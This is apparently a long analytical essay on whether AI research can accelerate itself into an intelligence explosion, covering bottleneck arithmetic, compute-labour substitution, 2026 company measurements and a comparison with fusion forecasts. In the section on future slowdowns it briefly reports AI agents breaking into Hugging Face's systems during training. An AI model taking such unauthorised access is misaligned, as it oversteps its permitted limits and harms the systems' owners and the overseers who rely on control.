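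Yampolskiy answers that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve undecidable problems, since there are plenty of solvable ones at every level of difficulty. That reply is sufficient, but he goes too far when he suggests that quantum computers would avoid most of these limits, because they can't solve undecidable problems either. Walsh points out that much of complexity theory describes the worst case, while AI mostly relies on approximate methods that work well in practice. He still expects even those methods to fail on some problems. But human researchers have always worked under the same mathematical limits and have kept building better machines.

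### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued that faster hardware can't produce a singularity unless someone writes the software, and that writing it requires a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow progress toward that understanding as theories of the brain grew larger and more complicated. They also argued that this progress is irregular, with unpredictable insights between long periods of laboratory work, so it doesn't follow a smooth exponential curve like the one for computer chips. They accepted that a singularity might occur one day, but thought it would take a very long time.

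AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out Allen's argument as numbered premises, which makes the weak step easier to find. Human-level software could come from understanding the brain, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen has to rule out all three to show that human-level AI won't arrive by 2045.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained a week later that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book and had ignored its arguments. One argument was that the genome contains far too little information to specify every circuit in the brain separately, so much of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. That would make the brain easier to understand than Allen supposed. The writer Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that understanding was unnecessary because engineers with good enough scans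 could simulate a brain that nobody could explain.

Developers built today's language models by training them on huge amounts of text, without brain scans or a theory of cognition, and still understand only partly how they work. This is closest to building something from scratch, and it shows that engineers can produce many intellectual abilities without first understanding how people have them. The complexity brake may still apply to AI research. If each advance requires more specialised knowledge than the last, research produces less per unit of effort, and β in the growth equation is higher. In that case, the brake is another cause of diminishing returns rather than a separate obstacle.

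### Thinkism and the time that experiments take

In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kelly accepts that a machine smarter than people may well exist by 2045, but he says "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly uses "thinkism" to mean the belief that intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. He criticises a scenario in which a new superintelligence works out how artificial proteins fold within hours, emails orders to several laboratories, and has the parts for a self-assembling nanomachine two days later. Kelly argues that no amount of reading would show how a cell ages, because the existing literature doesn't contain enough of the right data. Physicists a thousand times more intelligent than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A superintelligence also couldn't produce a working fusion reactor in a day by studying past nuclear experiments.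 People or machines have to run new experiments, and in biology these take days, months or years because they depend on how fast cells work. Simulations can run faster, but researchers still have to check them against real systems.

Suppose a treatment for ageing needs five rounds of four-year trials, with a year of analysis between rounds, so that the programme takes 24 years. If a machine did all the analysis instantly, the programme would still take 20. Running a thousand trials at once in each round wouldn't shorten the round. To save more time, the machine would have to reduce the number of rounds or find an early sign that predicts the final result, such as a chemical marker in the blood. Greater intelligence might well help with both, but only a long trial can show that the early sign is reliable.

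Protein folding has since become evidence for both sides. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. Computation therefore got much more out of existing data than Kelly's essay would suggest. But AlphaFold learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

Kelly makes a good case against an overnight transformation, though he hopes that a superintelligence would speed up discovery significantly. His argument applies least to research on AI software, the field that matters most for an intelligence explosion, because the experiments run on computers and researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to respond. They do still have to wait for chips and large training runs.

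### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Machines make 90 percent of the work 100 times faster, but the other 10 percent doesn't change. The first part now takes 0.9 days and the second still takes 10, so the project takes 10.9 days and is only about 9.2 times faster overall. Even if the machines did their part instantly, the project would be only 10 times faster.

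In general, if a share *s* of the work keeps its old speed and the rest becomes *k* times faster, the whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share that does not speed up | Overall speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster | Overall speed-up if the rest is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 1,000 |

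Once the slow part takes up most of the time, making the fast part faster helps little. But cutting the slow share from 10 to 5 percent would raise the speed-up from 9.2 to almost 17. Even a ninefold speed-up would be dramatic, since it would fit nine years of research into one.

The calculation assumes that the slow share stays the same, but researchers would have good reason to shrink it. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can occur even though AI never automates all of AI research, if the share of tasks left to people falls fast enough. As machines take over tasks, the researchers who did them move to the remaining ones, and strong results on some tasks partly make up for weak results on others. When people still do 10 percent of the tasks, his formula gives a ceiling of about 370 times the original research capacity, based on how much he assumes tasks can make up for one another. If they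 couldn't do so at all, the ceiling would be 10 times, as in the table.

But Tadepalli's model covers only the replacement of human thought by machine thought. It leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, which may be the slowest part. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. The paper also lists other possible bottlenecks, including high-quality data and the human "taste" for which ideas are worth trying.

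They also show how a bottleneck could make an acceleration temporary. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process comes to need no computing power at all, the total falls only by half. Some improvements also have a low limit. If code uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency, for example, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while on the parts of the work that AI does well, then stall until AI can improve the rest.

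### Whether thought can replace computing power

Amdahl's law treats the slow part as irreplaceable, but people can often use more of one input to make up for a shortage of another. A tailor short of cloth can waste less by cutting more carefully. But a bakery with one oven gains little from a tenth baker, because every loaf needs its time in the oven. AI researchers might save computing power by choosing experiments better, trying ideas on small models first and stopping unpromising runs early. It is unclear whether this would be enough if the supply of research labour grew a thousandfold and the supply of chips didn't grow.

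Economists measure how easily labour can replace computing power with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a fixed amount of computing power. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so extra labour helps at first but research effort approaches a ceiling. If σ is 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra labour alone achieves nothing.

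Whitfill and Wu worked out what this means for an explosion on fixed hardware. If σ is above 1, the familiar condition applies and r must exceed 1. If σ is 1, r must be higher, because computing power contributes part of the research effort and that part doesn't grow. If it contributes half, r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough as long as ideas keep getting harder to find. An explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as capability rises, and in that case a fixed team of human researchers could set one off without AI.

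Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to such a change by buying so much computing power that wages become a smaller share of their spending, this suggests that the two inputs are substitutes. Their main estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing power, companies use about 2.6 percent more computing power per employee.

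A second version of the estimate gave the opposite answer. It counted experiments close in size to the largest training runs instead of raw computing power. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though computing power became cheaper. This version put σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra research labour is useless without more experiments.

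| Data used | σ, counting computing power | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar. But calculating the price of computing power differently lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, although 1 is still within the margin of error.

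The data are also limited to 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing power used for training. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI suggests that experiments used several times as much computing power as final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would affect σ only if the error changed over the years. This problem is worst for the near-frontier version, which in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. That version also uses training computing power to explain a quantity that Whitfill and Wu calculated from training computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

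### Davidson's reply on computing power

A few months before those estimates appeared, Tom Davidson answered the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI had pointed to American manufacturing, where σ for labour and capital was about 0.7 in one study. Davidson calculated how fast AI software could improve if AI research had the same σ, with unlimited AI researchers and a fixed number of chips. If labour and computing power have equal weight, the maximum speed is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the current speed.

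| σ | Maximum speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 | no ceiling |

When σ is just below 1, small differences in its value greatly change the maximum speed. Whitfill and Wu's lowest estimate from raw computing power, 0.89, would limit it to roughly 300 times today's speed. So a σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration on fixed hardware but can still allow a very large temporary acceleration.

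Davidson expects σ to be higher in AI research than in manufacturing. Economic studies usually observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, and he calls it "heroic" to extend their results to a change of several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure only the effect of adding workers, not of making them better. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments at a given level of capability, so the supposedly fixed input would grow.

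A sceptic could reply that only near-frontier experiments matter for algorithmic progress. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the previous ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This is good evidence against a σ close to 0.

This is weaker evidence about what would happen with fixed hardware, because training runs kept growing throughout the period. Cunningham and colleagues cite research that found algorithmic progress of about 2.5-fold a year for frontier models, but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If new algorithms help mainly with larger training runs, they will stop helping much once the runs stop growing. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because those were the models they planned to build. With a fixed supply of chips, they might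 have looked for different algorithms.

Davidson's best guess puts σ between about 0.83 and 1, and he thinks that computing power would then be a serious constraint only late in an explosion. But his formula implies a tighter constraint at the lower end of that range. A thousandfold increase in research labour would make progress about 10 times faster, compared with 32 times if σ were 1, and a 100,000-fold increase would make it 20 times faster instead of 316. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training computing power, which counts better software as if it were extra hardware, could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new chips. His range for σ rests partly on his intuition that a ceiling on the speed-up below about 30 times is implausible, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a lower one.

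### Fast software and a slow economy

An intelligence explosion inside AI companies might not transform the rest of the economy, or might do so more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value. The software loop needs only narrow capabilities. They think these are more likely to accelerate in the near term, because AI improves most easily at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. AI might then solve old mathematical puzzles quickly while messier fields improve slowly.

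The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that change will be slow. They treat inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate steps. Adoption depends on how fast people and organisations can change, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They compare AI with electricity, which had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners reorganised production around them.

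Reports from companies fit this picture so far. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. Their answers reflect experience with earlier AI systems, so they are weak evidence about what much more capable systems would do.

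The best objection to treating slow diffusion as a general limit on AI progress is that an AI company can use its own AI to improve AI before any hospital or bank has changed its procedures. The comparison with electricity may also fail, because AI could do some of the reorganising itself, or run new firms that have no old procedures to replace.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a much stronger prediction, that rapid technological progress would drive an "industrial explosion", a rapid and sustained acceleration in industrial growth. The paper's formula for research combines cognitive labour with other inputs, and gives it a weight of 0.7 because labour accounts for around 70 percent of research spending. A hundredfold increase in cognitive labour would then raise research effort about 25-fold, even if nothing else changed. But the formula sets σ at 1, which means that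 adding cognitive labour alone can raise research effort without limit. That is a strong assumption for the experiments Kelly described, where more thought can't make a cell respond sooner.

The speed of the wider economy could also affect the software loop. If thought can replace computing power, an AI company could make rapid progress with the chips it already owns. If it can't, the company has to buy more chips, using money from customers or from investors who expect customers later. AI-driven chip design and production could ease the shortage, but people can still block new factories and data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition in the United States led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects, according to a count that Cunningham and colleagues cite from *The Economist*. Such obstacles could delay an explosion for years or decades. They are much weaker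 evidence that it will never happen, since factory owners did eventually reorganise their factories around electric motors.

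## Whether AI research is already accelerating itself

By 2026 AI systems were doing part of the research at the companies that build them, so people can now look for the feedback loop in measurements. Fast progress alone wouldn't be enough evidence of it, because a company that triples its staff and chips every year may double the capability of its models every few months without any help from those models. Shrinking doubling times would be better evidence if AI's own work was shortening them. Cunningham and colleagues include that condition in their definition of "self-sustaining acceleration", which is progress that speeds up even when nobody adds staff, chips or other outside inputs.

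People who say that AI has begun to improve itself often use a weak definition of self-improvement. Two researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution of models to better models. Others require growth faster than exponential, or a process that runs without people. The strictest definition, a process without people, hasn't been met. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. A workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how observers disagree about whether the same use of AI in research is the start of full automation or a mundane extension of older software tools.

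A loop could also start before anyone can see it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a threshold much like r = 1. Progress can be rapid below this threshold, and a loop can cross it at any level of capability and before progress visibly speeds up. In Davidson and Houlden's middle case, for example, each doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the last. A doubling time of four months would shrink only to about three and a half months after four more doublings, and no current measure of AI capability is precise enough to detect that change.

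### What Anthropic and OpenAI have measured

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates that the share of the company's AI research "led" by its Claude models rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. People supervise only the general direction of this work, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report.

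Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is an obvious weakness. The share could also rise because cheap agents take on extra tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do. The share can't exceed 100 percent, so the steep rise since February can't continue for long. Even if the 26 percent is accurate, it implies a modest gain in speed. If Claude now instantly does work that used to take 26 percent of research time, and everything else goes at the old pace, research becomes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher, because Claude also helps with work that people lead.

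Anthropic also gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Researchers fix the goal and the correctness checks in advance. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster.

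These two results are about four doublings apart, but they give only one average doubling time, so they can't show whether it is shrinking. The starting code also seems to have left much room for improvement. METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that people had already made this training 33 times faster in 82 steps. The models started from a version close to the end of that series, with up to $10,000 to spend on computing, and made only small contributions.

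METR estimated that each further 1% gain in the speedrun takes roughly 16 hours of human work, but stressed that this number is very uncertain. At that rate, making the code another 4 times faster would take about 2,200 hours, compared with four to eight hours on Anthropic's starting code. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent doing this kind of work to a robot that helps pick apples, and starts from the common observation that AI has so far taken only the low-hanging fruit. If that is right, a new model brings a burst of easy gains, and then progress depends on harder ideas again.

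OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes ordinary research work instead of a fixed test. In September the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

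The agents still need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but high-level planning remained a tiny part of the agents' output. Experiments per researcher also reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company's computing power grew considerably over the same period, so the agents may account for only part of that increase. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of its researchers' time.

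Code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where human reviewers can't keep up as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the steps that haven't sped up limit the overall gain. The bottleneck also makes the amount of code a poor measure of research speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody has shown that the company's models improved eight times as fast.

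### Evidence from the pace of progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. Benchmarks can't identify the cause of an acceleration, but a large enough one should still appear in their results. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI. That finding is consistent with the index, because AI leading a quarter of the research would by itself make the research only about a third faster.

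The best public measure of the overall pace of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI found that the highest score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. From September 2024 to September 2026, it rose about 14 points a year. So progress sped up once and then continued at a roughly steady rate. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, so the speedup came before coding agents could have done much research. If AI had since doubled the pace of progress, the highest score should now be rising by nearly 30 points a year.

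Older trends are also enough to explain the steady rate. Using Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying training computing power by *e* (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 points to a model's score, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They cite estimates that training computing power grew four- to fivefold a year and that algorithms became three times as efficient each year. Growth in computing power would then add 9 to 10.5 points a year and better algorithms about 7, for a total of 16 to 17.5. Both growth estimates date from 2024, before agents took over much of the coding, but together they can account for all the progress since. AI may still have contributed, because its help could have offset a slowdown elsewhere, such as ideas getting harder to find.

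METR's time horizon measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can usually complete. HotHardware gives Anthropic's figures as four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in early 2024, 90 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. The time horizon doubled about four and a half times in the first year and three times in the second, so the doubling time rose from under three months to four. A runaway would have shortened it. Three models from one company aren't strong evidence of a slowdown, but they show no acceleration. The test has also nearly reached its limit. METR found that Mythos Preview's time horizon was "at least" 16 hours and said it could hardly measure more without new tasks.

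Agents also do worse when nobody defines the goal for them. In two case studies described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went similarly. Two case studies can't establish how often agents fail, but they show that good engineering isn't enough for good research. Cunningham and colleagues cite better results on a narrower skill. In an April 2026 test of AI research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

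Naam had argued earlier that designing intelligence gets harder as it advances. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If he is right, agents produce much more code without getting better at the work that limits research. OpenAI's own figures show success rates rising, but for tasks its researchers chose to give to agents. Both findings could be correct, because people tend to delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage.

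### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calculate how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They break it into three steps and multiply the strengths of the steps together:

1. *More research effort produces better algorithms.* Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a 1 percent rise in effort eventually brings a 1 percent rise in efficiency. This is the *r* of the growth equation, with a value of about 1.
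2. *Better algorithms produce more capable models.* A 1 percent rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch index.
3. *More capable models add to research effort.* Nobody has measured the strength of this step.

For the loop to sustain itself, the 0.065 points must add at least another 1 percent to research effort, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research about 15 percent more productive.

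They then compared this threshold with recent experience. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code in early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold of 15 percent would have required a more than ninefold gain.

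Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those gains came over the same 16 points, they amount to only 2 to 4 percent per point. Research also depends on computing power, so making people four times as productive increases total research effort less than fourfold.

The threshold itself is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. The paper uses an estimate from 2024 but also lists higher ones that cover more of the work of building a model. If research effort still triples each year, these give quite different thresholds:

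| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, a gain of 9 percent per point would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The index shows no sign of this, which suggests that that estimate, the staff's estimate of their productivity or some other part of the model is wrong. The acceleration could also be too recent or too slight to see.

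Another problem is that 9 percent is an average over all 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to increase, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came over the last four points, the recent gain would be about 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. They conclude that the feedback is probably too weak to sustain an acceleration at present but appears to be getting stronger. In METR's note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

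The paper also offers a way to estimate the missing third step from what companies spend. It cites older research implying that one more point on the index is worth about as much as 15 to 30 percent more copies of the same model. How much this adds to total research depends on the share of research spending that goes to running AI models as researchers. That share would have to be slightly over half to reach the threshold if the 30 percent figure is right, and even spending everything on AI researchers would fall just short if the figure is 15 percent. No company has published the share. OpenAI did report in July 2026 that the part of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, so it can't have started above 1 percent.

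*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity follows within six years. This result is much more dramatic than that of the paper with the 15 percent threshold, which Halperin also co-wrote, but the two are compatible. The simulation assumes that AI has fully automated software research, whereas the calibration uses data from a period when people still directed it. The simulation also includes a second loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. Cunningham and colleagues leave this loop out of their calibration because it works more slowly.

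### Why steady progress so far is weak evidence for "never"

The measurements from 2026 are evidence against a runaway already being under way, but they are much weaker evidence that one will never happen, because believers and sceptics would expect nearly the same data at this stage. By Amdahl's law, most of the acceleration would come when AI took over the last few research tasks, and it hasn't yet taken over most research tasks.

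Chan and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper warned governments about an intelligence explosion, also treat it as uncertain. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed the paper in a personal capacity. According to InfoCom, the group accepts that a hardware shortage, the difficulty of fully automating research or diminishing returns could prevent or stop an explosion. They argue that full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop the most advanced models. They want governments to make companies report how much of their research is automated, how fast it progresses and what they spend on it. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for much of the same information because outsiders can't estimate how strong the loop is without it.

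The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening in the trends so far. But a trend that hasn't flattened may simply be exponential, and it doesn't reliably predict later obstacles.

Future slowdowns may be just as hard to interpret. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It did this after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. If the Epoch index rises more slowly because companies or governments hold research back, the slowdown will not show whether the loop could sustain itself.

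A sceptic would have much better evidence if AI did nearly all of the research for several years, on a roughly fixed supply of chips, and doubling times still didn't shrink. Even then, the result would apply only to the methods and capability levels tested, because the feedback can strengthen or weaken as models improve.

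## Why fusion power has stayed out of reach

People who doubt a singularity will ever come often compare it with fusion power, which scientists have been promising since the 1950s but which still supplies no commercial electricity. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the sun. Laboratories have achieved fusion reactions for decades, but a power plant has to do much more than produce them.

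### What a fusion power plant has to do

Most designs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. According to ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), the US government's plan for developing fusion, other fuels need at least five times the temperature. They also need at least ten times the product of density and confinement time, which is how long the fuel keeps its heat. Even with the easier fuel, a plant has to:

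1. Heat the fuel to more than 100 million degrees Celsius. It becomes a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons, in which the nuclei collide hard enough to overcome their electrical repulsion.
2. Confine it. Magnetic fields can hold a thin plasma away from the walls, or lasers can crush a fuel pellet so quickly that it burns before it flies apart.
3. Release more energy than the plasma absorbs.
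4. Generate more electricity than the whole plant consumes.
5. Make its own tritium, which is extremely rare in nature. Neutrons from the reactions can produce it in a surrounding blanket of lithium.
6. Survive those neutrons. They carry about 80 percent of the energy, and they damage the structure and make it radioactive.
7. Sell electricity at a competitive price.

Physicists measure the third step by the energy gain *Q*, the fusion power divided by the heating power that goes into the plasma. At Q = 1, called scientific breakeven, the two are equal. A power plant needs a much higher value. For example, if a plant turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity, and its heaters turn half of the electricity they use into heat in the plasma, the heaters draw 100 megawatts to deliver 50. At Q = 1, fusion adds another 50 megawatts of heat, and the plant turns the total of 100 into 40 megawatts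 of electricity, less than its heaters use. At Q = 4 it generates 100 megawatts, just enough for the heaters. At Q = 10 it generates 220, which leaves 120 to run the magnets, refrigeration and pumps and to supply customers.

*Fusion* (1979), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, distinguished scientific feasibility, engineering feasibility and commercial success. Scientific feasibility means a Q above 1. Engineering feasibility means that reactors can be made large enough to generate a great deal of energy, and commercial success means that they can do so safely and at a price people will pay. GAO expected fusion to take at least two decades from the start of commercialisation to contribute significantly to the energy supply.

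### Forecasts from 1955 to 1990

The best-known early forecast came from the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva in 1955. TIME's *The Atomic Future* reported that he predicted useful electric power from fusion by 1975. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, quotes him as saying only that "a method will be found" for releasing fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Some scientists at the conference thought even this highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted he was being conservative. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion power a long-range project.

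In February 1968 David Rose, a fusion researcher at MIT, thought that full-scale development could begin within five years. The magazine report, reprinted in Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, added that fusion might then take another 20 to 30 years to reach the power grid. On that schedule, it would have arrived between 1993 and 2003.

GAO's auditors found several missed target dates for breakeven, a more modest goal. In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress it would prove the scientific feasibility of magnetic fusion by 1980. Three years later it expected breakeven in the late 1970s. By 1979 the date had moved to the mid-1980s. The Department of Energy hoped for significant commercial power between 2025 and 2050, and GAO still thought its public statements were too optimistic.

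Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1987 that researchers would need another 30 years just to find out whether fusion could fulfil its promise (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1987). A government advisory committee, FPAC (1990), proposed a demonstration plant by 2025 and a commercial one by 2040.

| Year | Forecaster | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Bhabha | a method of controlled release by 1975 | none |
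| 1968 | Rose | power on the grid between 1993 and 2003 | full-scale development by 1973 |
| 1970 | Atomic Energy Commission | scientific feasibility by 1980 | none reported |
| 1976 | ERDA | demonstration reactor between 1990 and 2005 | one of four rising budgets |
| 1979 | Department of Energy | significant commercial power between 2025 and 2050 | success at every earlier stage |
| 1987 | Office of Technology Assessment | a verdict on fusion's promise by about 2017 | a substantial rise in funding, or a moderate one with closer international cooperation |
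| 1990 | FPAC | demonstration plant by 2025, commercial plant by 2040 | an immediate rise in funding |

Popik, in *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, found the joke in print in 1990, when the physicist Robert Park added that the wait now seemed to be 60 years. The joke combines forecasts of different achievements into one promise. Several of those forecasts depended on money that never came, and the period in which the Department of Energy predicted in 1979 that commercial fusion power would arrive has only just begun.

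### The 1976 plan and the "fusion never" chart

Many fusion supporters explain the delay with a chart based on the 1976 plan. It shows when fusion would arrive under several budgets, with a low one labelled "fusion never". According to a *New Yorker* account of the chart, quoted in Steger (2021), spending about $9 billion a year in today's money would have brought fusion energy by 1990, while about $1 billion a year would never have done so. The British physicist Steven Cowley told the magazine that the United States actually spent about the lower amount.

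The federal Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) set out five paths, which it called Logics. All its costs are in constant 1978 dollars and cover the period from 1978 until the first demonstration reactor starts up.

| Path | Demonstration reactor | Total cost | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, level of effort | perhaps never | no total | – |
| II, moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion | $0.58 billion |
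| III, aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion | $0.74 billion |
| IV, accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion | $0.92 billion |
| V, maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion | $1.55 billion |

The planners were less certain about the lowest path than the chart suggests. They wrote that at this pace a practical system "might never be built", but elsewhere in the same document they wrote that the demonstration reactor would come "far out in time". In their table, Path II takes twelve years longer than Path IV and costs more in total, because the laboratories have to be paid for every extra year.

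American consumer prices roughly quadrupled between 1978 and 2021, so the average for Path V is a little over $6 billion a year in 2021 dollars. The *New Yorker*'s $9 billion is probably the figure for a peak year.

Cowley's remark about spending is better supported. *Data for Figures*, an appendix from the Office of Technology Assessment, lists the actual budgets for magnetic fusion. They rose from $332 million in 1978 to $468 million in 1984, but the 1984 budget was worth only about $260 million in 1978 dollars. From 1978 to 1988, including the amount requested for the last year, the budgets totaled roughly $2.8 billion in 1978 dollars. That averages about $250 million a year, or $1 billion in 2021 dollars. Over the same years, Path II required $4.6 billion and Path III $7.3 billion.

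The physics blogger klotza (2016) claims that fusion funding has been lower since 1976 than it was that year. That is wrong for the first decade, because the inflation-adjusted budget stayed above its 1976 level until about 1986.

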